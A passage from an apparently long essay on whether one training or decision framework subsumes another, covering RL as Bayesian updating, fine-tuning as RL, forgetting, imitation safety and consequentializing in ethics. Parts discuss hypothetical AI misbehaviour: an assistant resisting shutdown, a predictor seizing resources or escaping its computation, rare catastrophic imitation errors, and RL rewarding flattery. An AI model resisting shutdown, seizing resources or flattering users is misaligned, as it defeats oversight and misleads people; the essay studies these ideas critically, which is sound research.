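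Shard theory fits the result more easily. Training could have produced influences that are active when a model compares outcomes but inactive when it writes an incident report. But the experiment also fits a sceptic's view that the models have no values, only habits of answering certain questions. Zhou and Ackerman mention related work by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences affected their donation advice and refusals but had mixed or no effects on task performance. A shard theorist would have to explain this pattern from the models' training, and predicting it in advance would support the theory more than explaining it afterwards.

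The same set-up could test the forecast that Dai and Turner largely agreed on. Researchers could repeat it at several points while a developer trains one model to carry out long tasks. If the model's shards are merging into a single utility function, the promised outcomes should begin to affect its essays, and the judges should prefer the essays it writes for the causes it ranks highest.

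## Reinforcement learning and imitation

To prepare language models for long tasks, developers usually train them with reinforcement learning (RL), after a much longer period of training them to imitate text. Some researchers have proved that the RL stage is a form of Bayesian inference, and others have proved that imitation is a form of RL. Both proofs are short, and small examples show how much each one establishes.

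### RL with a KL penalty as Bayesian updating

Let $\pi_0(x)$ be the probability that the original model gives to a text $x$, $r(x)$ the reward for that text, and $\beta$ the strength of the KL penalty. Developers look for the policy $\pi$ that maximizes

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}[r(x)] - \beta\, D(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

where $D$ is the same measure of distance as in the free energy formula. Korbak and colleagues show that the best policy is

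$$\pi^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, solve this equation for $r(x)$ and put the result into the objective. The terms containing $\pi_0$ cancel, which leaves

$$J(\pi) = \beta \ln Z - \beta\, D(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

Since $D$ is zero when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$ and positive otherwise, no other policy does as well.

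The formula for $\pi^*$ has the form of Bayes' rule, with $e^{r(x)/\beta}$ in the place of the probability of the evidence. Suppose a model can write only three texts:

| Text | Original probability | Reward | Best policy, β = 1 | Best policy, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| C | 0.2 | 2 | 0.53 | 0.80 |

When β is 1, the three products are 0.5 × 1, 0.3 × 2.72 and 0.2 × 7.39. Dividing each by their total, 2.79, gives the probabilities in the fourth column.

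A reward can be treated as evidence even though nobody has observed anything. Suppose an editor accepts every copy of C, 37% of the copies of B and 14% of the copies of A. If the original model keeps writing and the editor discards the rest, 53% of the accepted texts will be C. A company could therefore get the same mixture of texts without any training, by generating between two and three texts on average for each one accepted. Korbak and colleagues treat filtering and RL as two ways of approximating the same target.

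The target can be bad even though the equivalence holds. If C was rewarded for flattering the reader, the Bayesian update still raises its probability from 0.2 to 0.53.

The mathematics predates its use for language models. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026), which repeats the proof, notes that researchers already knew the result from work that treats decision-making as inference.

RL without the penalty is the limiting case as β shrinks towards zero, where the best policy puts all its probability on C. If B also had a reward of 2, the limit would keep B and C in their original proportion of 3 to 2. But with no penalty, every mixture of B and C would earn the same average reward, so the objective wouldn't determine which mixture the model ends up with.

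### Supervised fine-tuning as RL

To derive the opposite claim, we have to compare how the two methods change a model. In RL, developers often use a *policy gradient*. They let the model produce answers and, for each answer $y$, move the model's weights in the direction that raises $\log \pi(y)$, by an amount proportional to the reward. In supervised fine-tuning they simply raise $\log \pi(y^*)$ for the demonstrated answer $y^*$. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, rewrite the second as an average over the model's own answers:

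$$\nabla \log \pi(y^*) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\mathbf{1}[y=y^*]}{\pi(y)}\,\nabla \log \pi(y)\right]$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[y=y^*]$ is 1 if the model's answer matches the demonstration exactly and 0 otherwise. This looks like RL with a reward for exact copying, except for the hidden weight $1/\pi(y)$. If the model gives the demonstrated answer a probability of 1 in 1,000, the weight is 1,000, which makes up for how rarely the model would produce that answer.

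In related work from 2025, *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* fixes the *advantage* of every demonstrated word at 1, where the advantage is how much better an action is than the average one. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, prove that supervised fine-tuning is a special case of inverse Q-learning, a method for working out a reward from an expert's behaviour. They extracted a word-by-word reward from a fine-tuned model and used it to improve the model by RL. They computed this reward from the model's probabilities, much as an economist can compute a utility function from someone's shopping, so the result doesn't show that the model had been pursuing it.

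Equal gradients also don't make two objectives equal. *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) calls the RL version a "gradient surrogate" because the weights have to be recalculated as the model changes and then held fixed for each step. Suppose, for example, that seven out of ten people begin a reply with "Hello" and three with "Hi". A model that imitates them perfectly will say "Hello" 70% of the time. If it instead earns a reward of 1 for matching a randomly chosen person, it should always say "Hello", because it will then match 70% of the time, compared with 58% if it copies the mixture.

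The hidden weights account for the difference. When the model says each word half the time, the effective reward is 0.7/0.5, or 1.4, for "Hello" and 0.3/0.5, or 0.6, for "Hi". Once the model says "Hello" 70% of the time, both have an effective reward of 1, so training has no further effect on average. An ordinary reward doesn't shrink like this as the model gets better at earning it.

Wu and colleagues blame the hidden weight for poor generalization and cancel it by multiplying each word's loss by the word's current probability. A small Qwen model trained this way averaged 31.6% on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 18.0% after ordinary fine-tuning. In the greetings example, their method would push the model towards always producing "Hello". This is fine for arithmetic, where one answer is right, but bad for representing faithfully how people write.

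The answers in the formula are also hypothetical, since the model generates none during supervised fine-tuning. Li, He and colleagues point out that even if we imagine the model choosing the next word, all the words before it still come from the demonstration. A model that tends to make a mistake on its second line will therefore have to continue from that mistake in RL, but never during imitation.

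### Whether RL is the narrower framework

Korbak and colleagues conclude that RL is the narrower framework, because some methods that bring a model's distribution closer to a target aren't RL. They cite supervised training and generative distributional control, a method for steering language models that performs about as well as RL with the penalty. Both minimize $D(\text{target}\,\|\,\pi)$, whereas RL with the penalty minimizes $D(\pi\,\|\,\text{target})$. The first quantity is an average over texts from the target rather than the model, so they say that minimizing it isn't RL.

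The order matters when a model can't match its target. Suppose the ideal is to write 49% short summaries, 2% medium ones and 49% long ones, and a small model can learn only one of two mixtures:

| Mixture the model learns | $D(\pi\,\Vert\,\text{target})$ | $D(\text{target}\,\Vert\,\pi)$ |
|---|---|---|
| One third of each length | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| 96% short, 2% medium, 2% long | 0.58 | 1.24 |

RL with the penalty favours the mixture of mostly short summaries because it avoids lengths the target rarely includes, while supervised training favours the even mixture because it covers every length the target includes.

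Whether supervised training falls outside RL depends on what may count as a reward. To write RL with the penalty as plain reward maximization, Korbak and colleagues use a reward that depends on the policy itself:

$$r'(x) = r(x) + \beta\big(\ln \pi_0(x) - \ln \pi(x)\big)$$

If such rewards are allowed, every training objective counts as RL. For any score $F(\pi)$ of the policy as a whole, we can give every text the reward $F(\pi)$, which makes the average reward $F(\pi)$ too. We therefore learn nothing about an objective by calling it RL in this sense, just as we learn nothing about the twitching robot by assigning it a utility function.

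If the reward must instead be fixed in advance, a mixture such as 70% "Hello" and 30% "Hi" can never be RL's only best policy, because its average reward can't exceed the reward of the best single text. But the KL penalty can produce such a mixture, so training with the penalty isn't RL under this stricter definition either. Korbak and colleagues need the looser definition to count training with the penalty as RL, and the stricter one to exclude supervised training.

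Their causal claim, that RL with the penalty works because of the penalty, is more interesting. To show how a model collapses without the penalty, Korbak gives the example of a model rewarded for including the word "Paris". It ends up mentioning Paris as often as it can, although one mention would have been enough.

This describes the end point of training, which developers may never reach. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) reports that models trained by RL with no KL penalty stayed closer to their originals than models fine-tuned on demonstrations. A commenter on Korbak's online version of the argument had made a similar point, that developers could drop the penalty if their algorithm limits how far the model moves at each step.

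Collapse isn't always a failure either. Another commenter objected that a model should usually give the answer that looks best, not a random sample of good ones. Korbak replied that much depends on whether we want a decision-maker or a model of how texts are distributed. That seems right, and it means neither framework suits every use of a language model. Korbak and colleagues also say the Bayesian account doesn't yet explain why reward grows roughly with the square root of the distance from the original model during training.

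### When online and offline training should agree

Developers can use people's preferences between summaries to train a language model in two ways. In *offline* training, they adjust the model directly to make the preferred summaries more likely. In *online* training, they use the comparisons to train a reward model, which scores summaries, and then improve the language model using scores for summaries it has just written. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that under certain conditions the two methods give the same policy.

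Suppose people prefer summary A to summary B 75% of the time. The standard model of such choices, named after Bradley and Terry, is

$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(A)-r(B))}}$$

A reward model that fits the data will therefore score A higher than B by $\ln 3$, or about 1.10. If RL then maximizes the score plus a bonus for variety, it makes A three times as probable as B, because $e^{\ln 3} = 3$. The offline method treats the policy's own log probabilities as the scores, so it produces the same ratio without training a reward model.

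The theorem assumes that both methods find the exact optimum and that reward models and policies can express the same set of reward functions. If developers also want to keep the policy close to an original model, the network must be able to represent the best policy. Under these conditions, training a reward model first adds a step without improving the result. Swamy and colleagues also give a reason to expect this step to do harm, since passing data through a reward model can lose information about people's preferences but can't create any.

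In practice, training through a reward model helps. Swamy and colleagues compared offline and online training on a summarization task and tried to keep everything else equal. Both methods used the same starting model, comparisons and number of training steps. Both also used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. In the online version, the model wrote 25 summaries of each post, and the ones the reward model scored highest and lowest became the new pair. With GPT-4o as the judge, online training won by roughly 10 to 12 percentage points, whether the researchers used all the comparisons or only a fraction.

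Both versions used DPO but took their preference pairs from different sources, so this gap isn't evidence that a reward-maximizing formula beats an imitative one.

To find the cause, the researchers nearly tripled the training examples by adding more posts, labeled by the same reward model. This barely helped, which counts against the idea that more samples make the search easier. Online training still improved the model when all the comparisons came from a narrow set of texts, so broader data wasn't the whole explanation either.

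They suggest instead that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. Similarly, Anna can check a route through a maze just by seeing that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, but to find her way from anywhere she has to know the right turn at every junction. If networks learn simple functions from less data, a reward model can learn the checking rule from a limited number of comparisons. Online training then only has to search the policies that are best under some simple rule, whereas offline training searches all of them.

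This also explains how two things can be interchangeable in theory but not equally easy to learn. Swamy and colleagues write that isomorphisms, or exact translations, "aren't necessarily a two-way street". Converting a policy into one of the scoring functions it implies takes only a logarithm, but finding the best policy for a simple reward requires solving an RL problem.

The researchers tested the explanation in two cases where writing a summary should be about as easy as judging one, so the advantage of online training should disappear. When they asked for summaries of only two words, online training gained about 1 percentage point at most. It gained nothing when they scored summaries by how many words they shared, in order, with one that a person had written. Judging by that rule requires knowing the person's summary, and anyone who knows it can copy it.

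The two-word test is a little weak because such short summaries leave less room for any method to improve. The word-matching test is better on this point, since a second round of offline training raised the score slightly, which shows that the models still had room to improve. Reward models much smaller than the summarizing model also picked out good summaries almost as well as large reward models did. The explanation is therefore well supported for summarizing, but it would be more convincing if other researchers found the same pattern in long tasks, where Swamy and colleagues expect a larger gap.

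### What each method does to old abilities

Training on a new task can damage abilities a model already has, which researchers call *forgetting*. Shenfeld and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and software tool use, and a robot model on picking up a can. At similar levels of success on the new task, RL damaged old abilities less than supervised fine-tuning did.

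They traced the difference to how far training had moved the model from its original behaviour on the new task. To study this with little compute, they built a toy problem in which a network is given a handwritten digit and must classify it as odd or even by outputting any digit of the same parity. Suppose the original network, given a 4, outputs "4" with probability 0.5, "8" with 0.2 and "7" with 0.3. Moving the 0.3 from "7" to the two even answers, in proportion to their original probabilities, gives a perfect score and a distance of only 0.36, measured by the same $D$ as the penalty. If a teacher labels every even digit "8", imitating those labels also gives a perfect score, but the distance is 1.61.

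A curve based on this kind of distance accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in the toy problem and 71% in the language models. Shenfeld and colleagues then worked out the labels that would require the smallest change and trained a network to imitate them. It forgot even less than the RL network. Imitating the outputs of an RL-trained network gave about the same results as RL. The forgetting therefore came from the labels people usually give, not from imitation itself.

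RL tends to stay close to the original model because it starts from answers that the model already gives. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also attributes the reduced forgetting to *on-policy* data, meaning data the current model produces, rather than to the KL penalty. In its experiments, supervised training on answers that the model regenerated once per pass through the data was enough to reduce forgetting substantially.

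*On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning* (2026), a more recent paper, complicates this. It studied distillation, in which one model learns from another, and found that the size of the training steps mattered more than whose answers the model trained on. At the same step size, training on the model's own answers usually caused slightly more forgetting. The order of the terms in $D$ also mattered. Accuracy on the new task stayed between 71% and 73% with the order that supervised training uses, but ranged from 35% to 72% with the reverse order.

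These findings may be compatible, because smaller steps usually leave a model closer to where it started, and Shenfeld and colleagues would expect such a model to forget less. But the findings make it hard to believe that on-policy data protect a model from forgetting regardless of what else a developer does.

### Generalization and new abilities

*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) responds to a popular slogan from 2025, that supervised fine-tuning memorizes while RL generalizes. It argues that many comparisons of the two methods measure only whether a model keeps its old abilities, not whether it applies a new skill more widely. It also argues that these comparisons don't separate the effect of the method from differences in data, training settings and the strength of the original model.

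Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, compared RL with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) using equal amounts of data. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems and then gave it twelve tests of other kinds of reasoning. RL raised the average score on these tests from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT on one correct solution per problem did about as well as RL on mathematics but worse on the other tests.

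But RL had produced eight attempts at each problem. When Hou and colleagues gave supervised fine-tuning as many correct solutions as RL had found, about 39,000, most of the gap disappeared. When they added about 98,000 attempts with wrong answers, supervised fine-tuning caught up with RL. Supervised fine-tuning did better than RL when it used the same amount of data, with 90% from a model that RL had trained and 10% from a larger model.

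This is strong evidence against the slogan, but it doesn't make RL unnecessary, because the best demonstrations came mainly from a model that had already been through RL. Part of the generalization reported in the average scores may also be good formatting. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options per question, the original model scored 9.2% and one fine-tuned version scored 1.1%, far below what guessing would usually give. The fine-tuned version was probably failing to present its answers in the expected form.

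Copying the wrong answers seems to have helped here, which is awkward for the view that imitation is RL, because an RL algorithm would make those attempts less likely. Hou and colleagues suggest that many of them contained good intermediate steps.

RL also needs successful attempts to reward. If a model solves a problem on one attempt in five, eight attempts will include at least one success 83% of the time, but if it solves the problem on one attempt in a thousand, that falls to less than 1%. This is why the survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls demonstrations essential when a model can't produce enough successes on its own. Where a reliable reward exists, the survey recommends imitation first and then RL.

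Tsilivis and colleagues (2026), in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, analyse why that order can work. Their main example is parity, deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. Suppose 10% of the demonstrations count through the string step by step and are always right, while 90% jump to an answer and are right half the time. A model that imitates them will count 10% of the time. If each round of RL keeps only the correct answers, the odds of counting double every round, so after five rounds the model will count 78% of the time. If none of the demonstrations had counted, the model would never have started counting. Tsilivis and colleagues prove, for a simplified model, that imitation followed by RL learns parity efficiently as long as the long, step-by-step demonstrations aren't vanishingly rare.

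### Behaviour that the objective never scores

A developer who knows only that two objectives are equal still doesn't know which texts the model will train on, which answers it will try, which of several equally good solutions it will reach, or how it will handle situations that didn't come up in training. Suppose two models always add two-digit numbers correctly, one by carrying digits and the other by looking up a memorized table. Any objective that scores only two-digit sums gives them the same result, but only the first can add four-digit numbers.

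Supervised fine-tuning trains a model only toward answers that somebody has already written, so the worry that a model will find unwanted ways of earning reward doesn't automatically apply to imitation. A model could still learn dangerous habits by imitation, depending on what the demonstrations contain and how the model generalizes from them.

### How much of a language model comes from imitation

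Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2026 that language models still get most of their abilities from imitation. He thinks this matters for safety because building abilities by reinforcement learning (RL) tends to produce a ruthless pursuit of high scores, whereas imitation produces roughly human behaviour, including human faults. He expects developers' growing use of RL to dilute whatever niceness the models learned from people.

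As evidence, Byrnes noted that models' written reasoning was still mostly readable, even though RL often rewards only the final answer and so gives models little reason to keep it readable. He also cited some experiments in which models without RL, given up to a thousand tries, could solve most of the problems that RL-trained models solved. He acknowledged that these experiments used older, open models and that another paper had reached the opposite conclusion.

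He also compared the two stages in bits, where each bit doubles the probability of success. Suppose imitation raises a model's chance of completing a task from $10^{-100}$ to 1 in 1,000, and RL then raises it to 90%. Imitation has contributed about 322 bits and RL about 10.

A commenter objected that bits differ greatly in importance. Knowing which pastry a bakery is famous for has almost nothing to do with a model's safety, while changing the model's goals might take very few bits and matter a great deal. Another commenter said that the rise from $10^{-100}$ to 1 in 1,000 may be useless in practice, whereas the rise to 90% completes the task. Byrnes agreed that RL makes a big practical difference and that his argument put no firm limit on how quickly niceness would disappear.

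The measure is therefore better evidence for his claim about where abilities come from than for any claim about safety. If a small amount of RL is enough to change a model's goals, RL's small share of the bits doesn't show that the model is safe, and Byrnes called this a bad sign for a future with more RL.

If one company trains a model by RL and another trains a model to copy its published reasoning, Byrnes also counts the second model as a product of RL, although its training objective was pure imitation. This is sensible given his interest in safety, since the second model's habits came from RL. His distinction therefore depends on the history of the training data, which can't be determined by showing that two objectives are mathematically equivalent.

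### Whether imitation is safe

*Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) makes the strongest case for imitation. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few who did would accept human extinction. An advanced imitator should imitate people well, so it should be unlikely to take control and let everyone die.

Most of Cohen and Hutter's paper answers arguments for the opposite view. One, which they take from Yudkowsky, is that a powerful predictor needs an inner part that decides what to think about, and that this part might seize resources to achieve its goal of accurate prediction. Cohen and Hutter reply that the inner part would do this only if it believed that its choices affect the outside world. They argue that all its experience fits the simpler belief that its choices affect only the calculation it belongs to, so it would have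 no reason to look for a way out of that calculation.

In another scenario, taken from Paul Christiano, a predictor might seriously consider that intelligent beings are broadcasting its data and will insert a well-timed "mistake" to gain influence. Cohen and Hutter answer that those beings would have to choose which world to imitate. A predictor could use the same method of choosing without supposing that the beings exist, and this simpler explanation would fit the data just as well.

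These replies are good, but they rely on the imitator being accurate in the cases that matter. Suppose a model behaves exactly like a person except that it does something catastrophic in one decision out of a million. Its expected penalty for imperfect imitation is about one millionth of a nat per decision, far too small to notice in training. A critic still has to explain why the rare errors would be catastrophic and not merely silly, and Cohen and Hutter's rebuttals make that harder. It is also unclear how much human history should reassure us, since no person has ever been able to run as a million copies at once, as an AI could.

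Byrnes has a different reason for doubting that this safety argument will help much. He thinks imitation alone can't produce the sort of AI people should worry about most, so developers will add some other kind of learning.

### The AlphaZero test

In *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, Byrnes distinguishes keeping track of new information from building new knowledge. A 15-year-old can become a world expert in 20 years, and he doesn't think any system of notes could replace those years of learning. He imagines a language model that has watched another program learn the video game Breakout over a million steps. The model's weights are frozen once its training ends, so it would have to reproduce the effects of a million changes to the other program's weights without changing its own.

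Byrnes grants that an ideal imitator could copy a learning process. Solomonoff induction covers every program, so it would eventually find the one that does the learning, but a real language model is limited to what its own network can compute. Imitation can copy anything in the ideal limit, but this doesn't show that a trained transformer comes close to that limit.

Some commenters thought Byrnes had defined "real" continual learning too narrowly. One asked why a model that stores facts in a database and uses them later wouldn't count. Another pointed to new methods that quickly update a model's weights from a document. Byrnes replied that neither was what he meant. When someone suggested retraining a model on what it had worked out, he said the learning would then come from the retraining program, not from imitation. These answers are consistent, but if he could reclassify every success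 this way, no result could be evidence against his claim.

He had already proposed a way around this problem in an argument with Cole Wyeth, an AI safety researcher whose alignment plan relied on the safety of imitation. The proposal uses AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself:

1. Train AlphaZero from scratch until its Elo rating, the standard measure of chess strength, reaches 2500, about the level of a grandmaster. Then stop.
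2. Train a transformer on the whole history of AlphaZero's improvement up to that point.
3. Freeze the transformer and let it continue the pattern of improvement, with no further training and no self-play.
4. See whether it can play at a rating of 3500.

A player rated 3500 should score about 99.7% against one rated 2500, so success would be obvious. Byrnes felt very strongly that it would fail.

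Wyeth first agreed that the claim was false. He then said that future imitation methods would succeed, and that he hadn't realized Byrnes meant to include them. But he wanted the imitator to have a chess simulator and to play about as many games as AlphaZero, which Byrnes's rules forbid. Gwern Branwen, a writer on AI, had also argued that a language model could do without AlphaZero's special search program by writing out Go positions with an estimate of how good each move is, looking ahead, correcting its estimates, and then training on the corrections. Byrnes didn't dispute most of this, but said that such a system would change its weights and so would no longer be a pure imitator.

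The test helps here by replacing a partly verbal dispute, "Can imitation learn to learn?", with an answerable question, "Can this frozen transformer reach 3500 without practice games?" Researchers could run one version under Byrnes's rules and another that allows practice games but no changes to the weights. They could start with a cheaper experiment, such as stopping at 1000 and checking whether the model reaches 1500.

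They would also need a comparison, because chess programs usually play better with more time per move. A transformer that reached 2700 might have learned how AlphaZero improves, or it might just be spending more time on each move. Giving the 2500-rated AlphaZero the same computing power would help show which. Reaching 3500 would refute Byrnes's prediction, but a failure would count only against the kind and size of transformer tested.

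The result would also matter for Wyeth's plan. If a frozen imitator could keep improving as people do, Cohen and Hutter's argument might cover much more capable systems. Otherwise, developers who wanted such systems would have to add another learning method, and they could no longer rely on the safety of pure imitation. Byrnes gave the example of a program that learns Pac-Man from people who are kind to the ghosts. If its developers then let it keep learning by RL, with the game's score as the reward, it will soon stop being kind to the ghosts.

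## When a subsumption claim settles a disagreement

Byrnes's chess test could force him to change a prediction, and we can hold subsumption claims to the same standard. A subsumption claim *settles* a disagreement if, once both sides accept it, at least one of them has to change a prediction, a plan or their view of who must produce evidence next (the burden of proof). Dai and Turner largely agreed that shards would merge into something like a utility function, but by this standard their agreement settled little about safety.

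### The argument in full

Suppose Anna expects an AI assistant made of shards to let its users switch it off, because training has given it a strong shard for doing what they ask. Paul replies that her assistant is a special case of a utility maximizer, and that utility maximizers resist being switched off. An argument like his has three premises:

1. The wider framework can express every claim of the narrower one.
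2. The translation preserves what the two sides disagree about.
3. The wider framework's other commitments come with it.

Paul concludes that Anna should expect her assistant to resist.

Anna can start by asking whether Paul has translated her whole view. People often translate a few convenient examples and assume that the rest will follow. For instance, Anna thinks that some plans never occur to the assistant, and a utility function wouldn't show that. Paul can reasonably answer that he only needs to translate the claims that bear on switching the assistant off.

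He then has to preserve those claims. Anna believes that the assistant learned its obedience in conversations, so she expects it to obey less reliably when it controls a robot arm. If Paul's utility function only records that the assistant obeys in conversations, it loses this prediction. He can add it, but he has to get it from Anna. If the two of them only care about conversations, Paul can fairly say that the loss is harmless.

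Paul's argument fails when he applies other claims about utility maximizers to Anna's assistant, such as the claim that they resist shutdown. To count the assistant as a utility maximizer, he had to allow a utility function that gives its highest score to shutting down on request, and an agent that maximizes this function will shut down on request. The claim about resisting shutdown was about agents with a narrower kind of utility function, which depends on results such as the number of paperclips in the world. Paul has used "utility maximizer" in a wide sense to include the assistant and in a narrow sense to predict what it will do.

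Paul could reply that a capable assistant won't keep such an unusual utility function for long, because developers reward finished tasks and an assistant can't finish tasks while it is off. Anna should take this forecast about training seriously, but Paul could have made it without calling the assistant a utility maximizer.

### Banning the contested word

Some disagreements survive a translation only because the two sides use a word differently. In *Verbal Disputes* (2011), the philosopher David Chalmers offers a way to detect them. He begins with William James's story about a man who walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving, so that the trunk is always between them. The man goes round the squirrel if that means being north of it, then east, south and west, but not if it means being in front of it, then to its right, behind it and to its left. Once people separate the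 two meanings, they have nothing left to argue about.

Chalmers's test is to ban the contested word and ask the two sides to state some part of the original dispute that they still disagree about. If they can, the dispute wasn't only about words, and if they can't, it probably was. When people are arguing about what something is, he suggests replacing its name with two new terms, one for each side's definition.

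Anna and Paul could call an agent a *maximizer-1* if some function of its whole history fits everything it does, and a *maximizer-2* if it works out which action leads to the best result, in both new and familiar situations. Everything is a maximizer-1, so they agree that the assistant is one. They may disagree about whether it is a maximizer-2, and they certainly disagree about whether it will let people switch it off. Their dispute was therefore partly verbal, and Paul's translation dealt only with that part.

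The test also helps with the claim that supervised fine-tuning is a special case of RL. Two developers who stop using the term "RL" may agree about the data, the loss and the gradient but still disagree about whether a model that learned from demonstrations will look for unintended ways to earn a high score.

Chalmers points out that words sometimes matter for practical reasons, as when a court has to decide what counts as murder. If a law required extra safety tests for every model trained by RL, companies could have to pay for more tests if someone proved that supervised fine-tuning is RL. But a judge would probably care more about what the legislators had in mind than about the proof.

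Cohnitz (2020) argues that the right response to a merely verbal dispute is to declare it over. Wrongly diagnosing a dispute as verbal can therefore end a discussion that people needed to have. Chalmers warns that this could happen if a language had only one moral word, "good". Banning that word would leave people unable to state any moral disagreement they had.

### Rewriting every moral theory

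Moral philosophers have also argued for decades about a subsumption claim. *Consequentialism* is the view that an act is right if and only if no available alternative has a better outcome. Its best-known version, utilitarianism, ranks outcomes by total happiness. A critic might object that it would be wrong for a judge to convict an innocent man to prevent a deadly riot, even if doing so produced the most happiness.

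Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, describes a typical reply. The consequentialist agrees that the conviction is wrong, counts the violation of the man's rights as part of the outcome, and ranks that outcome lower. The critic can then be a consequentialist too and has, in Brown's words, "been assimilated." James Dreier had described the general method in 1993, which is to build whatever features of an act a theory treats as morally relevant into the consequences. He later warned against distinguishing outcomes too finely.

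This can take some ingenuity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* gives the example of Abe, who could stop Bert and Carl from breaking their promises by breaking one of his own. Most people think he shouldn't. But two broken promises are worse than one, so if the ranking of outcomes were the same for everybody, he should break his. Philosophers such as Douglas Portmore therefore let the ranking depend on who is choosing. Abe has a special responsibility for his own promises, so he should prefer the outcome in which he keeps his.

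The most mechanical procedure ranks the outcome of every permitted act above the outcome of every forbidden one. It resembles Shah's recipe for the twitching robot, because we need to know the theory's verdicts before we can write down the ranking. A similar procedure works in reverse. Kant held, roughly, that right acts show proper respect for humanity. Someone could make utilitarianism Kantian by adding that an act respects humanity exactly when it maximizes happiness. This reversal, which critics such as Benjamin Sachs and Paul Hurley have discussed, makes it hard to claim that consequentialism wins just because it can include its rivals.

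The rewriting did achieve something. Anyone who had said that no consequentialist could condemn the judge had to take it back. It also helps people apply moral rules when they are uncertain, which is why the philosopher Seth Lazar uses it. A rule against convicting the innocent gives no guidance on how sure a judge must be. Suppose we give convicting an innocent person a score of −10, releasing a guilty one −1, and a correct verdict 0. If the probability of guilt is $p$, the judge should convict when

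$$-10(1-p) > -p$$

which means when $p$ is above 10/11, or about 91%. The original rule doesn't supply these numbers, however. A score of −100 for convicting the innocent fits it just as well, and raises the threshold to 99%.

### Where the rewriting fails

Brown proves that some moral theories resist the treatment. He takes consequentialism to mean that there is exactly one ranking of outcomes, the same for everybody, and that the right acts are always those whose outcomes come top among the available ones. Let $R_i(A)$ be the set of options that a theory counts as right when person $i$ chooses from the set $A$. A theory is consequentialist in Brown's sense if and only if, for any people $i$ and $j$, any sets $A$ and $B$, and any options $x$ and $y$ that belong to both sets:

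$$R_i(A) = R_j(A)$$

$$R_i(A) \neq \varnothing$$

$$\text{if } x \in R_i(A) \text{ and } y \notin R_i(A), \text{ then } y \notin R_i(B)$$

The top line requires the same verdict for everyone who faces the same options. The common view of promises violates this requirement. On that view, if Abe and Bert each face a choice between an outcome where only Abe breaks a promise and one where only Bert does, each should choose the outcome where he keeps his own. The middle line requires that some option is always right. It rules out a theory on which every violation of rights is forbidden and people sometimes can't avoid committing one.

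The bottom line rules out theories that ask people to do well enough. Suppose a theory permits any act that produces at least 80% of the greatest well-being available:

| Well-being of the three options | Minimum required | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120, 100, 80 | 96 | 120, 100 | 80 |
| 100, 80, 60 | 80 | 100, 80 | 60 |

When 120 is available, the option worth 100 is right and the option worth 80 is wrong, so a ranking would have to put 100 above 80. When 60 replaces 120, both are right, so the ranking would have to put them level, which a fixed ranking can't do if it already puts 100 above 80.

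Consequentialists can respond by letting the ranking vary with the person or the options, or by accepting a ranking that goes in a circle, so that every option is worse than some other and all of them are wrong. Dreier considers theories with such dilemmas implausible and dismisses them. Brown objects to relative rankings because they leave no single thing, the good, that everybody ought to maximize.

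Part of this argument is about the word "consequentialism". Ted Sider proposed a theory that lets you give your last aspirin to a stranger with a mild headache, even if your own headache is severe. It uses one ranking that counts everybody's well-being and another that leaves yours out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts this as a form of consequentialism, while Brown's proof excludes it. Without using the word, we can still say that the theory permits you either to keep the aspirin or to give it away, and that no single ranking of the kind Brown requires will reproduce its verdicts.

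Brown considers his result good news for consequentialism, because a view that could include every moral theory would have no content. He compares "the good", defined as the thing people ought to maximize, with phlogiston. "The substance that burning releases is a substance that burning releases" sounds trivially true, but no such substance exists. Similarly, there may be no single thing that everybody ought to maximize.

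### Why the moral disputes survived

The rewriting did not settle the original dispute about the judge. Utilitarians still have to approve of the conviction if it maximizes happiness, and the critic still condemns it. The consequentialist who "assimilated" the critic did so by adopting the critic's verdict, which is arguably a concession to the critic.

Philosophers also kept disagreeing about explanations. W. D. Ross argued in 1939 that if broken promises are bad, this is only because breaking a promise is wrong. Portmore thinks the reverse, that our reasons for acting come from our reasons for preferring some outcomes to others. In a more recent example, the mafia will kill five strangers unless you kill a sixth. Christopher Howard objects that the consequentialist version explains your duty to refuse by a self-indulgent preference for clean hands, when the real explanation is the value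 of the person you would kill. A consequentialist can answer that this person's value gives you your reason to prefer not killing him.

Dreier regards two theories that agree about every act as mere variants in notation, like temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit. This is reasonable if all we want is a list of verdicts. But suppose Anna believes that right acts maximize happiness, while Paul believes that right acts obey God and that God wants people to maximize happiness, so they agree about every act. If someone convinced them that God wanted people to torture children for fun, only Paul would have to change his mind about torture.

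Assuming we can rewrite a theory in this way, S. A. Schroeder (2017), in *Consequentializing and Its Consequences*, thinks the more important question is whether we should. Portmore thinks we should because consequentialism contains a uniquely compelling idea. Hurley replies that the compelling idea is that people may always choose the best *option*, which nearly every moral theory accepts. It is much less obvious that they may always bring about the best *outcome*, as the judge's case shows. The rewriting therefore shifted the burden of proof to consequentialists, who had shown that their framework could include many rivals but now had to explain why anyone should prefer the new version.

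### Asking utility theory for a prediction

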